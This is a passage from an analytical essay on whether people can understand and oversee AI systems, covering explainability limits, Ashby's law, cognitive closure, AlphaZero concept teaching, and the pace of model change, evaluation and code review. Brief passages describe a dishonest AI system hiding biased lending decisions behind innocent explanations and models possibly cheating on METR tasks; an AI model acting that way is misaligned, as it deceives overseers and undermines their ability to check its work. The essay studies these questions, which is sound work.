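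Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain the parts that matter for the use at hand. This advice is sensible, but their inequality supports it less than they suggest. A program can always print the answer, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer. The inequality therefore never implies that a one-page answer needs an explanation much longer than a page. They also say that the average complexity of correct answers is practically impossible to calculate, and they infer that it is high for language because nobody could get a computer to write good text before large language models.

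Their standard of faithfulness is also very high. An explanation counts as completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to recover the AI's probabilities to any desired precision. Doctors' explanations of diseases don't meet a comparable standard.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Two results from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seem to support the size argument by a different route. The law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s, concerns how much a regulator can do with a limited number of responses. Suppose that a gardener can either close or open the vents of a greenhouse, and that eight kinds of weather would produce these temperatures in °C:

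| Weather | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vents closed | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Vents open | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |

The gardener gets the steadiest temperature by closing the vents in weather 1 to 4 and opening them in weather 5 to 8. That leaves four possible temperatures: 16, 18, 20 and 22. No other rule can do better. With eight kinds of weather and two responses, the gardener must use at least one response for four or more kinds of weather, and no temperature appears twice in the same row. In general,

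number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The gardener would need at least eight vent settings to hold the greenhouse at a single temperature. If the gardener represents people and the weather represents an AI system, the law seems to imply that people can't control a system with far more states than they have responses.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proven under perfect information and infinite speed. These conditions are ideal for a regulator, so a gardener who misread the weather or reacted late would do no better. The formula also assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A working off switch breaks this assumption because it leads to the same outcome whatever the machine was doing. The law counts outcomes as different even when the differences don't matter. If the tomatoes do well anywhere between 15 and 23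 °C, two vent settings are enough.

### The good regulator theorem

The good regulator theorem, by Roger Conant and Ashby, is known by the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Brcic and Yampolskiy state more carefully that the simplest optimal regulator must behave as an image of the system under a homomorphism, a mapping that can merge many states into one but preserves the relevant structure. The gardener's rule is such an image. It merges eight kinds of weather into two groups, "close" and "open", and contains nothing else about the weather. So a regulator can be a model in the theorem's sense and still be much smaller than the system it regulates.

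Conant and Ashby consider only the simplest optimal regulators because others can include pointless complications. Suppose the greenhouse had two identical levers for closing the vents and the gardener tossed a coin to choose between them. The temperatures would be just as steady, but the weather would no longer determine which lever the gardener pulled, so the gardener's behaviour would not be an image of the weather.

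The restriction to optimal regulators matters more for AI. A gardener with hardy plants who accepts any temperature from 8 to 22 °C could leave the vents open all year without modelling the weather. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal, and that a theorem about regulators that are merely good enough would be interesting. The existing result covers only optimal ones, so it doesn't show that people need a model of an AI system to keep it within acceptable limits, let alone a model as large as the system.

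### What the impossibility claims rest on

Yampolskiy presents unexplainability as an impossibility result. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes Yudkowsky, who distinguishes between calling something "impossible" because somebody has proved it so from stated axioms and calling it that only because the speaker can't see any way to do it. Yampolskiy says he is aiming for a proof.

Brcic and Yampolskiy later listed more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and recorded which ones have proofs. They marked unexplainability as not proven, and also incomprehensibility, the claim that there are accurate explanations nobody could completely understand. They noted that both claims assume that an explanation is a mathematical proof, and that either the system is honest or the person has the full model. Unexplainability then relies on Gödel's theorem that some true statements have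 no proof within a given formal system, Tarski's theorem that a formal system cannot define its own notion of truth, or both.

The assumption that explanations are proofs comes from the 2019 paper, where Yampolskiy matches each decision with a conjecture about whole numbers and each explanation with a proof of that conjecture. Since some true conjectures have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about, which is a serious weakness. If the question is why a network refused a mortgage, a complete proof always exists, though a uselessly long one, because the network's calculation is finite and anyone could write out its steps. Gödel's theorem could matter if the question were whether a decision was the best possible one. Yampolskiy has this question in mind when he says that a chess program could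 explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But people often want to know why a system did something, even when it was a mistake, rather than whether the decision was correct.

### Lossy explanations, abstraction and external memory

A critic can accept the theorems about exact explanations but object that people seldom need exact ones. Yampolskiy answers that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it". He and Brcic later supported this by arguing that many simplified explanations fit the same decision, so a person who sees only the decision can't tell which of them is true. A system whose interests conflict with that person's could therefore make harmful decisions that have innocent explanations. For example, a lender's system might refuse applicants because of where they live, but only when it could plausibly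 blame their income.

Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, and they assume the system is dishonest. Their argument is most worrying for systems that explain themselves. If people use a separate tool to explain the system, a dishonest system has to anticipate the tool as well as the person. An honest system's simplified explanation can still leave out something important by accident.

Abstraction is a reply to the claim that a person can't hold enough in mind. If people can divide a system into ten parts, each of those into ten more, and so on, twelve levels are enough to cover a trillion items. Someone could get from the whole system to any single item in twelve steps, considering no more than ten things at a time. People control their own bodies in a similar way. Jiang observes that much of the complexity of behaviour can lie in the structure of the body and the lower levels of neural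 control, so a person can decide to pick up a cup without deciding what each muscle fibre does.

A defender of the size argument can reply that a network may not divide into parts that can be understood separately. A hundred features can interact in 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and summarizing each feature separately would miss all of these interactions. Yampolskiy quotes the writer David Weinberger, who argued in Wired in 2017 that the variables in some models affect one another in ways too particular to yield general principles. But most of the possible interactions might be negligible, as they are between most pairs of molecules in a gas. Researchers have to study real networks to find out, because counting possible interactions, like counting states, can't settle the question.

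The remaining reply is that people don't have to keep everything in their heads. Someone who could count only to seven would lose track of eight nested brackets but could check them easily with tally marks on paper. A person with a one-terabyte disk has access to at least as many states as a trillion-parameter network that stores each parameter in one byte, so the pigeonhole argument no longer applies to the person and disk together. Yampolskiy partly concedes this, saying that in practice people are a weaker class of machine than a superintelligence, but that in theory, given infinite time, they belong to the same class.

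His defender can argue that time is still a limit. The disk stores the weights, but whatever a person learns from it still has to pass through the same slow channel. If people divide the reading, each of them learns only a fragment of the network. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that two brains share no memory, and anything that passes between them has to go out through one person's muscles and in through the other's senses. Telling a colleague everything would take about as long as learning it did, so a team can pool its knowledge only if each member can summarize what they know. A computer can do the reading far faster, but it also has to give people a short answer.

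## Are some ideas beyond human minds altogether?

Even if a computer could read an entire network and sum it up in one sentence, that sentence would be useless to people if it depended on a concept that no human mind can form. According to the closure argument, AI systems use some concepts of this kind. Unlike the size argument, which is about how much detail a mind can take in, the closure argument is about the kinds of idea a mind can have.

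An idea can be beyond a mind's understanding without being too big for its memory, and vice versa. Nobody could memorise a trillion digits of pi, but each digit is easy to understand, and they could be written down instead. A school textbook can explain the idea of an electron in a paragraph, but a monkey presumably could never grasp it, even with pencil and paper.

### Cognitive closure

McGinn gave the standard definition in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. A monkey may be able to grasp something a rat cannot, and a person something a monkey cannot. McGinn regards minds as biological products that, like bodies, suit some tasks better than others. A property is no less real because some creature cannot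 grasp it, just as infrared light existed before anyone could detect it.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, note that the philosopher Jerry Fodor called this condition "epistemic boundedness". The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between problems, which people have not solved but could, and mysteries, which they could never solve. Vlerick and Boudry add that a limit counts as cognitive closure only if it comes from the mind itself. People can't observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this isn't cognitive closure, because no other being in our place could either.

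McGinn imagines a mind in which every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds worked. Such a mind could watch salt dissolve in water but could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never find out why the salt disappears. It might still notice that there was something to explain. Feeling permanently baffled could therefore be a sign that an explanation is beyond a mind's reach, but an unreliable sign. John Locke concluded in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks wrong.

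McGinn argues that people can't grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. Anyone who understood the theory would know what that experience is like, which people apparently can't know.

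These arguments are about subjective experience, so they give no reason to think that people are closed to the concepts a network uses to play chess or assess a mortgage. McGinn's more general point, that nothing guarantees that people can grasp every truth, does apply to AI. But he calls this "just a possibility claim" and looks for further reasons before concluding that people are closed to anything in particular. Anyone who argues that people are closed to something in an AI network needs further reasons too.

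### The cat and the calculus

Yampolskiy's "incomprehensibility" is not quite a closure claim, because an accurate explanation might simply be too long for people to understand completely, even if they could grasp every concept in it.

*Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022) comes closer to a pure closure argument. Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, writes that no one should expect us to teach calculus to a cat, and asks why we should expect machines to be able to explain things to us. He puts a cat's brain at about 10 trillion synapses and a human brain at about 100 trillion. The largest language model he mentions, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion parameters, and such models had been growing roughly tenfold each year. He expected them to match the human brain within a few years and overtake it by the end of the decade.

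Parameters and synapses are not equivalent units, as we have seen, but the analogy would be doubtful even if they were. People have ten times as many synapses as cats and can learn calculus, which cats can't. This doesn't show that the extra synapses are the reason, or that another tenfold increase would make a further range of concepts learnable.

Schwartz also gives an example from his own field. Top quarks are particles that break up almost immediately, and physicists traditionally recognise them from signs in the debris, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data recognises them significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities from the network, but it always outperforms those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks this extra margin is the key to the network's power and that the unexplained part will keep growing.

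The margin shows that the simple quantities leave something out, but that could be thousands of small corrections, each easy to understand by itself, rather than a concept. If so, the example supports the size argument instead. Schwartz does suggest that machines may have concepts more powerful than symmetry, which physicists value because it simplifies their theories, and that people may never understand these concepts. He gives no example, and it is hard to see how he could, so his case for closure depends mostly on the cat example.

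### Does language make people different in kind?

The cat is a good analogy only if people would be to an advanced AI system what cats are to people. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, a question posted on the web forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt this. People have built aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees could never do however long they tried. The writer can't think of anything similarly useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation couldn't do within the lifetime of the universe. An AI system might think faster, remember more and follow many lines of thought at once, but on this view it would only solve the same problems sooner.

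Language and writing could explain why people differ from other animals in what they can understand. The writer suggests that human languages are universal, so people could at least describe any problem, and could store the description electronically if it was too long to remember. People can also pass on half-finished work, so work on a problem can continue after everyone who started it is gone. Unlike a cat, which can't be told that calculus exists, a person who lacks a concept can be told about it, given a definition and shown what it is good for.

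Language may still be unable to express every idea. A notation for whole numbers can express infinitely many of them but can't express one half. People extended their notation to include fractions, but only because they could conceive of fractions. The writer's failure to think of examples is also weak evidence that no ideas are beyond human minds, because people would struggle to name ideas they can't form, even if there were many. The writer agrees that being able to describe a problem is different from being able to solve it.

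The post also concedes, more importantly for AI, that a mind with a larger working memory might learn abstractions too large to fit into a human brain. If an idea had fifty parts that made sense only together and could not be grouped into fewer items, people could write down every part and still not see how they fit together. The limit on how much people can hold in mind would then also limit which ideas they can understand. Nobody knows whether there are important ideas like this, because people have so far understood complicated things by finding ways to group their parts.

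### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that there are no concepts people are inherently unable to grasp. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains are Turing-complete, which means that they can run any computer program if they have enough time and memory.
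2. The only limits on what a brain can compute are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can remove those limits by adding hardware, including whatever hardware an AI system uses.
4. If a concept needed a special piece of brain, that piece would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do its job.

His example for the fourth step is a person born without the part of the brain needed for love. If a device sent the rest of the brain the signals that the missing part would have sent, and adjusted the same chemicals, that person could feel love.

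Deutsch also thinks that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have proofs that some questions are undecidable, but calling it arrogant to think people can understand everything doesn't show that they can't. He says that even if a law of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write the function as f(x) and study its properties, although they couldn't always calculate its value.

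The claim that people are universal explainers is weak where it moves from hardware to concepts, because it needs the further premise that human programming can already reach any explanation. Deutsch guesses that apes could be given a fully human intellect if someone could make intricate enough changes to their neurons. If so, an ape's hardware is adequate, or nearly so, and its programming keeps it from understanding quantum mechanics. The same could be true of people at some higher level.

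Deutsch supports this premise by treating creativity as something people have and animals lack. He says a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest relies on a very sophisticated program in its genes, but it can't tell a story about the chase. Telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. Patel replies with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle to get through the door, though it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it, which looks like limited creativity. If limited creativity is possible, people's creativity may have limits too. Deutsch answers that a program for jumping onto branches would also work on door handles. That may be right about the cat, but it doesn't show that limited creativity is impossible.

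Patel also points to differences between people. He cites a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not perform tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and he doubts that they could all come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch blames culture and motivation, and compares these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel then points out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Deutsch suggests that parents may be responding, without realising it, to some unmeasured trait that twins share. This is possible, but Patel is right that it requires a trait that researchers have missed and parents reliably detect. Even so, inherited differences in IQ could be differences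 in speed and memory, which Deutsch's theory allows. The twin results are therefore stronger evidence against his explanation of individual differences than against his claim about what people could ever understand.

A more serious objection is that a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Turing-completeness guarantees that a person with enough paper and time could work through any program by hand, even the program of a mind with a concept no human has. But doing so would not give the person that concept, just as working through a language model's multiplications would not explain its answers.

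Deutsch can reply that he wants the extra hardware to become part of the person's thinking, as the device for love does. A person whose brain had been extended this way might well understand the new concept, but might be unable to explain it to anyone with an ordinary brain. The people who have to supervise AI systems in the near future will have ordinary brains. Both sides could be right if human minds as they are now can't grasp some ideas but people can extend them until they can.

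### Theories that nobody can picture

One way to resist the closure argument is to ask how much people need to grasp. Vlerick and Boudry call people representationally closed to something if they could never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they could never get an intuitive sense of it. People can intuitively grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth. They can also have a true theory without intuitively grasping it. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once, which perhaps nobody can picture, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe such particles accurately. Mathematicians handle infinity in the same way.

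Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of confusing the two. They argue that his evidence, people's bewilderment when they try to make sense of consciousness, shows at most that a theory would be hard to grasp intuitively, not that scientists couldn't find, test and use it. They also quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observes that a moving earth and deadly microscopic organisms once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now.

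This is a good reply to McGinn, but it doesn't refute closure, as Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge. Somebody still has to be able to form the theory, and giving a cat writing tools wouldn't enable it to come up with Schrödinger's equation. A copy of a network's weights wouldn't count as a theory of the network either, because Vlerick and Boudry require a coherent set of claims that fits the facts and is represented in an intelligible medium.

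Their distinction makes understanding an AI network a more modest goal. Researchers would not need to be able to picture a concept inside the network if they could find it and say when it was active and what it changed. They would know enough to predict the effect of altering it, much as a mechanic can predict the effect of replacing a thermostat. Experiments would have to show whether researchers can do this with a concept that people don't already have.

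### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Although it never saw a human game, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that it learned many concepts familiar to human players, which researchers could recover from the network's activations.

The overlap may be smaller in the parts of a network that matter most. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers. This suggests that the deeper layers represent positions differently from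 people, though people might still be able to learn what those layers do.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and then to teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with continuations it rejected, and looked for a list of numbers, v, that told them apart:

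minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations at step t of the preferred and the rejected continuation. The product v · z, the sum of the products of matching numbers in v and z, measures how strongly a position shows the concept. The preferred continuation must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, favours a v that is mostly zeros, which keeps the concept simple.

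This method produces many candidates, including known ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. To find useful ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time on positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the training helped, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

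Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

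| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (a quarter) to 24 out of 51 (nearly half). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report that the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, was 0.12. But the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for results that vary this much between concepts. The improvement would still be larger than chance alone usually produces, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

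The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The second set of puzzles could have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters might have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas, but they can't rule it out. A comparison group that studied other positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped show whether the grandmasters learned a particular concept or something general about AlphaZero's style.

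One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour worked because the pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. White could then profitably give up the queen, normally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

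A chess player can follow every part of that explanation. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. They are therefore poor examples of ideas beyond human minds, since people would expect to be able to learn a new combination of old concepts. The researchers also find it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The grandmasters could often explain why a move was good, but the study doesn't show that anyone could state the general idea behind it.

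The experiment is good evidence against a sweeping version of the closure argument, in which people can't learn anything from a machine's concepts unless they already have those concepts. It can't show that people could learn all of them, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, which removed the least teachable candidates before the grandmasters saw any puzzles. The rejected 97.6% don't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people either, because the test was whether a network could learn them, and many may not have been useful concepts. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed, the grandmasters had studied it all their lives, and AlphaZero could supply a worked answer to every puzzle.

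## Can a system change faster than people can study it?

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero partly because its training was over, so its concepts didn't change during the experiment. According to the speed argument, people will often lack this advantage. A system can change faster than they can learn how it works, even if it is small enough to study and uses only concepts they can grasp.

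Here, "change" can mean that a network's activations change during a run, that its weights change during training, or that developers replace one model with the next. Each kind of change needs its own version of the argument, because people can freeze or repeat some more easily than others.

### Runs and training

For a single run, the argument is that a system computes and acts too fast for anyone to follow. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that autonomous systems operate faster than people can react and "outpace human supervision and understanding".

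The speed of a run is a serious problem for oversight, but it doesn't prevent people from understanding the run afterwards. Air-crash investigators can spend a year studying the last minute of a flight because the aircraft carried a recorder. People who study a network are even better off, since they can replay the whole run as slowly as they like. But a recording doesn't help someone who has to stop a harmful action before it happens. Liu and Xu include enough time for an informed choice in their account of human control, and a system that acts in milliseconds doesn't allow that time unless its designers make it wait for approval.

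Every step of training changes a network's weights, so an explanation could be out of date a moment after somebody finished it. Developers can avoid most of this problem by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that people can study while training continues. At 16 bits per parameter, a thousand checkpoints of a trillion-parameter network take up 2 petabytes, which is a lot of storage but a small expense for a company that can afford to train such a network. If the developers also keep the data and settings, they can rerun the training between two checkpoints. Anyone who only wants to know how the finished network works can ignore most of its history.

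Recording and freezing give people more time, but they don't reduce the amount to study. A thousand checkpoints contain a thousand times as many numbers as one. For runs and training, the speed argument therefore becomes the size argument, so it too depends on whether the record has a short, accurate summary.

### Replacement and learning in use

A checkpoint helps less when developers replace a model. Researchers can study the old model indefinitely, but if they take two years to explain it, they may end up with a correct explanation of a model that everyone else has stopped using. This matters less if much of the explanation also applies to the new model.

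A system that keeps learning while people use it makes this difficulty worse. Its developers could save a checkpoint every night, but a finding about Monday's weights might not be true of Friday's. If a thousand customers each had a copy that learned from them, researchers would have a thousand diverging systems to study. To replay how one of them changed, somebody would have to keep everything it had encountered, including its users' private messages. Most chatbots avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed in use. But an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, can change its behaviour even with fixed weights if it saves notes and reads them later.

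Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the European Union's AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after its release. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", but much of its approach relies on assessing a system before it reaches the market, which is less useful if the system keeps changing.

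What people learn about a system can also stop being true when only its surroundings change. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Freezing the weights would not have prevented this, so although freezing makes a system easier to study, it does not necessarily make it easier to predict.

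### An illustrative model of study and growth

A simple model shows what happens when a system grows while people study it. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a system has 100 parts and doubles in size every year, and that people understand 10 parts at the start and 10 more each year. After t years, the share they understand is

(10 + 10t) ÷ (100 × 2ᵗ)

In a second version of the example, half of what people know about the system also goes out of date each year because developers replace the parts it describes.

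| Year | Parts in the system | Understood, nothing out of date | Share | Understood, half out of date each year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 15 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 17.5 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 18.8 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 60 | 1.9% | 19.7 | 0.6% |

In the version without losses, people understand six times as many parts after five years as they did at the start, but the share of the system they understand has fallen by four-fifths. With losses, they never understand more than 20 parts, because at 20 they would forget 10 a year and learn 10. This limit doesn't depend on growth. If the system stayed at 100 parts but half of them changed every year, people would still never understand more than 20.

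People can keep up with a system that doubles each year if their capacity for study doubles too. If they learn 10 parts in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, the share they understand stays at 10%. If half their knowledge also goes out of date each year, the share settles at about 6.7%. Human reading speed won't double every year, so this growth would have to come from more researchers, better tools or AI systems that do some of the research.

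All these results assume that people learn about the system one part at a time. Suppose instead that the 100 parts have 100 different designs, and that the system grows only by adding copies of them, much as the retina contains many copies of each type of neuron. People who begin with 10 designs and learn 10 more a year will know all of them after nine years. The share of the system they understand rises from 10% to 100%, even as it grows from 100 parts to 51,200. A general rule that holds for old and new parts alike also raises the share people understand as the system grows, and it doesn't go out of date when a part is replaced.

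The speed argument therefore needs evidence that new systems differ from earlier ones in ways that existing knowledge doesn't cover, as well as a fast rate of change.

### How often the leading model changes

The top-scoring AI model changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a report on Epoch's count from July 2026, the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

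Individual companies replace their own models quickly too. Epoch AI's table lists five Anthropic models released in just over four months of 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May) and Fable 5 (9 June). A six-month research project could have started with the first of these and ended after the release of the last.

But a change of leader may not be a large change. The Decoder notes that recent jumps between leaders have been faster but smaller than GPT-4's. Some may not be real differences. In the same table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while each score's range of uncertainty is more than 10 points wide. The index also measures how well models perform, so it can't show whether a new leader works differently inside. The seven-week figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long knowledge about a model stays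 useful, although it is a fair estimate of how long the model stays in first place.

### Tests that reach their ceiling

Testing what a system can do is easier than explaining how it does it, but people have had trouble keeping up even with the testing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

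A test like this needs tasks long enough that the best models fail some of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Little more than three months later, on 8 May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimates near that limit were already uncertain. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

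People do most of the slow steps in this work. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs needed to evaluate a model should in theory take about a day, but a full evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. Staff have to set up access to the model, repair broken tasks and check by hand any run in which the model may have cheated. METR also pays skilled people to do most of the tasks so that it knows how long they take, and a person needs two working days to attempt a 16-hour task. METR doesn't have the capacity to measure every notable model, and it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a result.

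This is still a practical limit. METR and Epoch AI have since built MirrorCode, a test in which an AI system works for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%, so the test could still measure improvement at that time. Evaluators can make harder tests, but each one takes longer to build, and within months models can improve so much that it no longer measures their progress.

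### Writing code faster than people review it

Software companies' records give a more direct measure of people falling behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the shared code. The study used records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

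The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People examined more changes in the later period than in the earlier one, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. Of the 100, about 39 received a written comment and 11 received no human review. Of the 310, about 65 received a comment and 99 received no human review. The number that nobody examined therefore grew about ninefold. In the illustrative model, the stock of knowledge likewise rises while the share falls.

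He and colleagues found no sign that quality had suddenly dropped. Developers later reversed about the same proportion of changes as before, and the merge rate fell only slightly. The researchers warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. Comments are also only a rough sign of understanding, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and was keen on them, so other companies may have changed less. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports less human review in open-source AI projects as signs of automation increase.

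The study is an example of the lag it describes. The newest model it covers is Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had released at least four more by the time the paper appeared in July. The main finding probably still applies, though, because it concerns human reviewers' limited time, which a new model doesn't change.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude, working at once, finished in 11 days. Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of its models before release.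 There is outside evidence that the result works well enough to use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version is running on a great many computers.

If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, an assumed figure, 535,496 lines would take

535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,339 hours ≈ 167 eight-hour days

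Sixteen readers working eight hours every day could have kept up on average, but not at the peak, when Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy 195 readers. The recording is also longer than the program, since the copies of Claude produced 690 million tokens before the merge. Everything in the project was open to inspection, but at three-quarters of a word per token and 238 words a minute, one person would need about 18 working years to read those tokens.

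Sumner says he read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on other checks. Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million individual checks, and because the suite was in a third language, it worked unchanged on the translated program. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. When Sumner found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting each instance by hand, so he was studying the process that wrote the code more than the code itself.

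Sumner could also rely on what he and his colleagues already knew. Claude translated the program file by file and kept its structure, so he claims that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. If he is right, hardly any of their knowledge went out of date even though every line changed, and the annual loss in the model was close to zero. Counting changed lines, or replaced models, can therefore greatly exaggerate how much there is to learn.

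The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since repaired. Most of them show how old knowledge can mislead, because they came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line in the Zig version carried out a step and checked its result. The corresponding Rust instruction runs only in the versions programmers use for testing, so the version for ordinary users skipped both the step and the check, and part of the program stopped working. Someone who knew the old code well would have been especially likely to think the new line was correct.

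People may not be able to keep up with a neural network in the same way. Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, and Sumner asked for a translation that stayed close to the original. Nobody instructs a training program to make the inside of a network readable or keep it close to an earlier version. Researchers have to check whether a new network resembles its predecessor closely enough for old findings to carry over.
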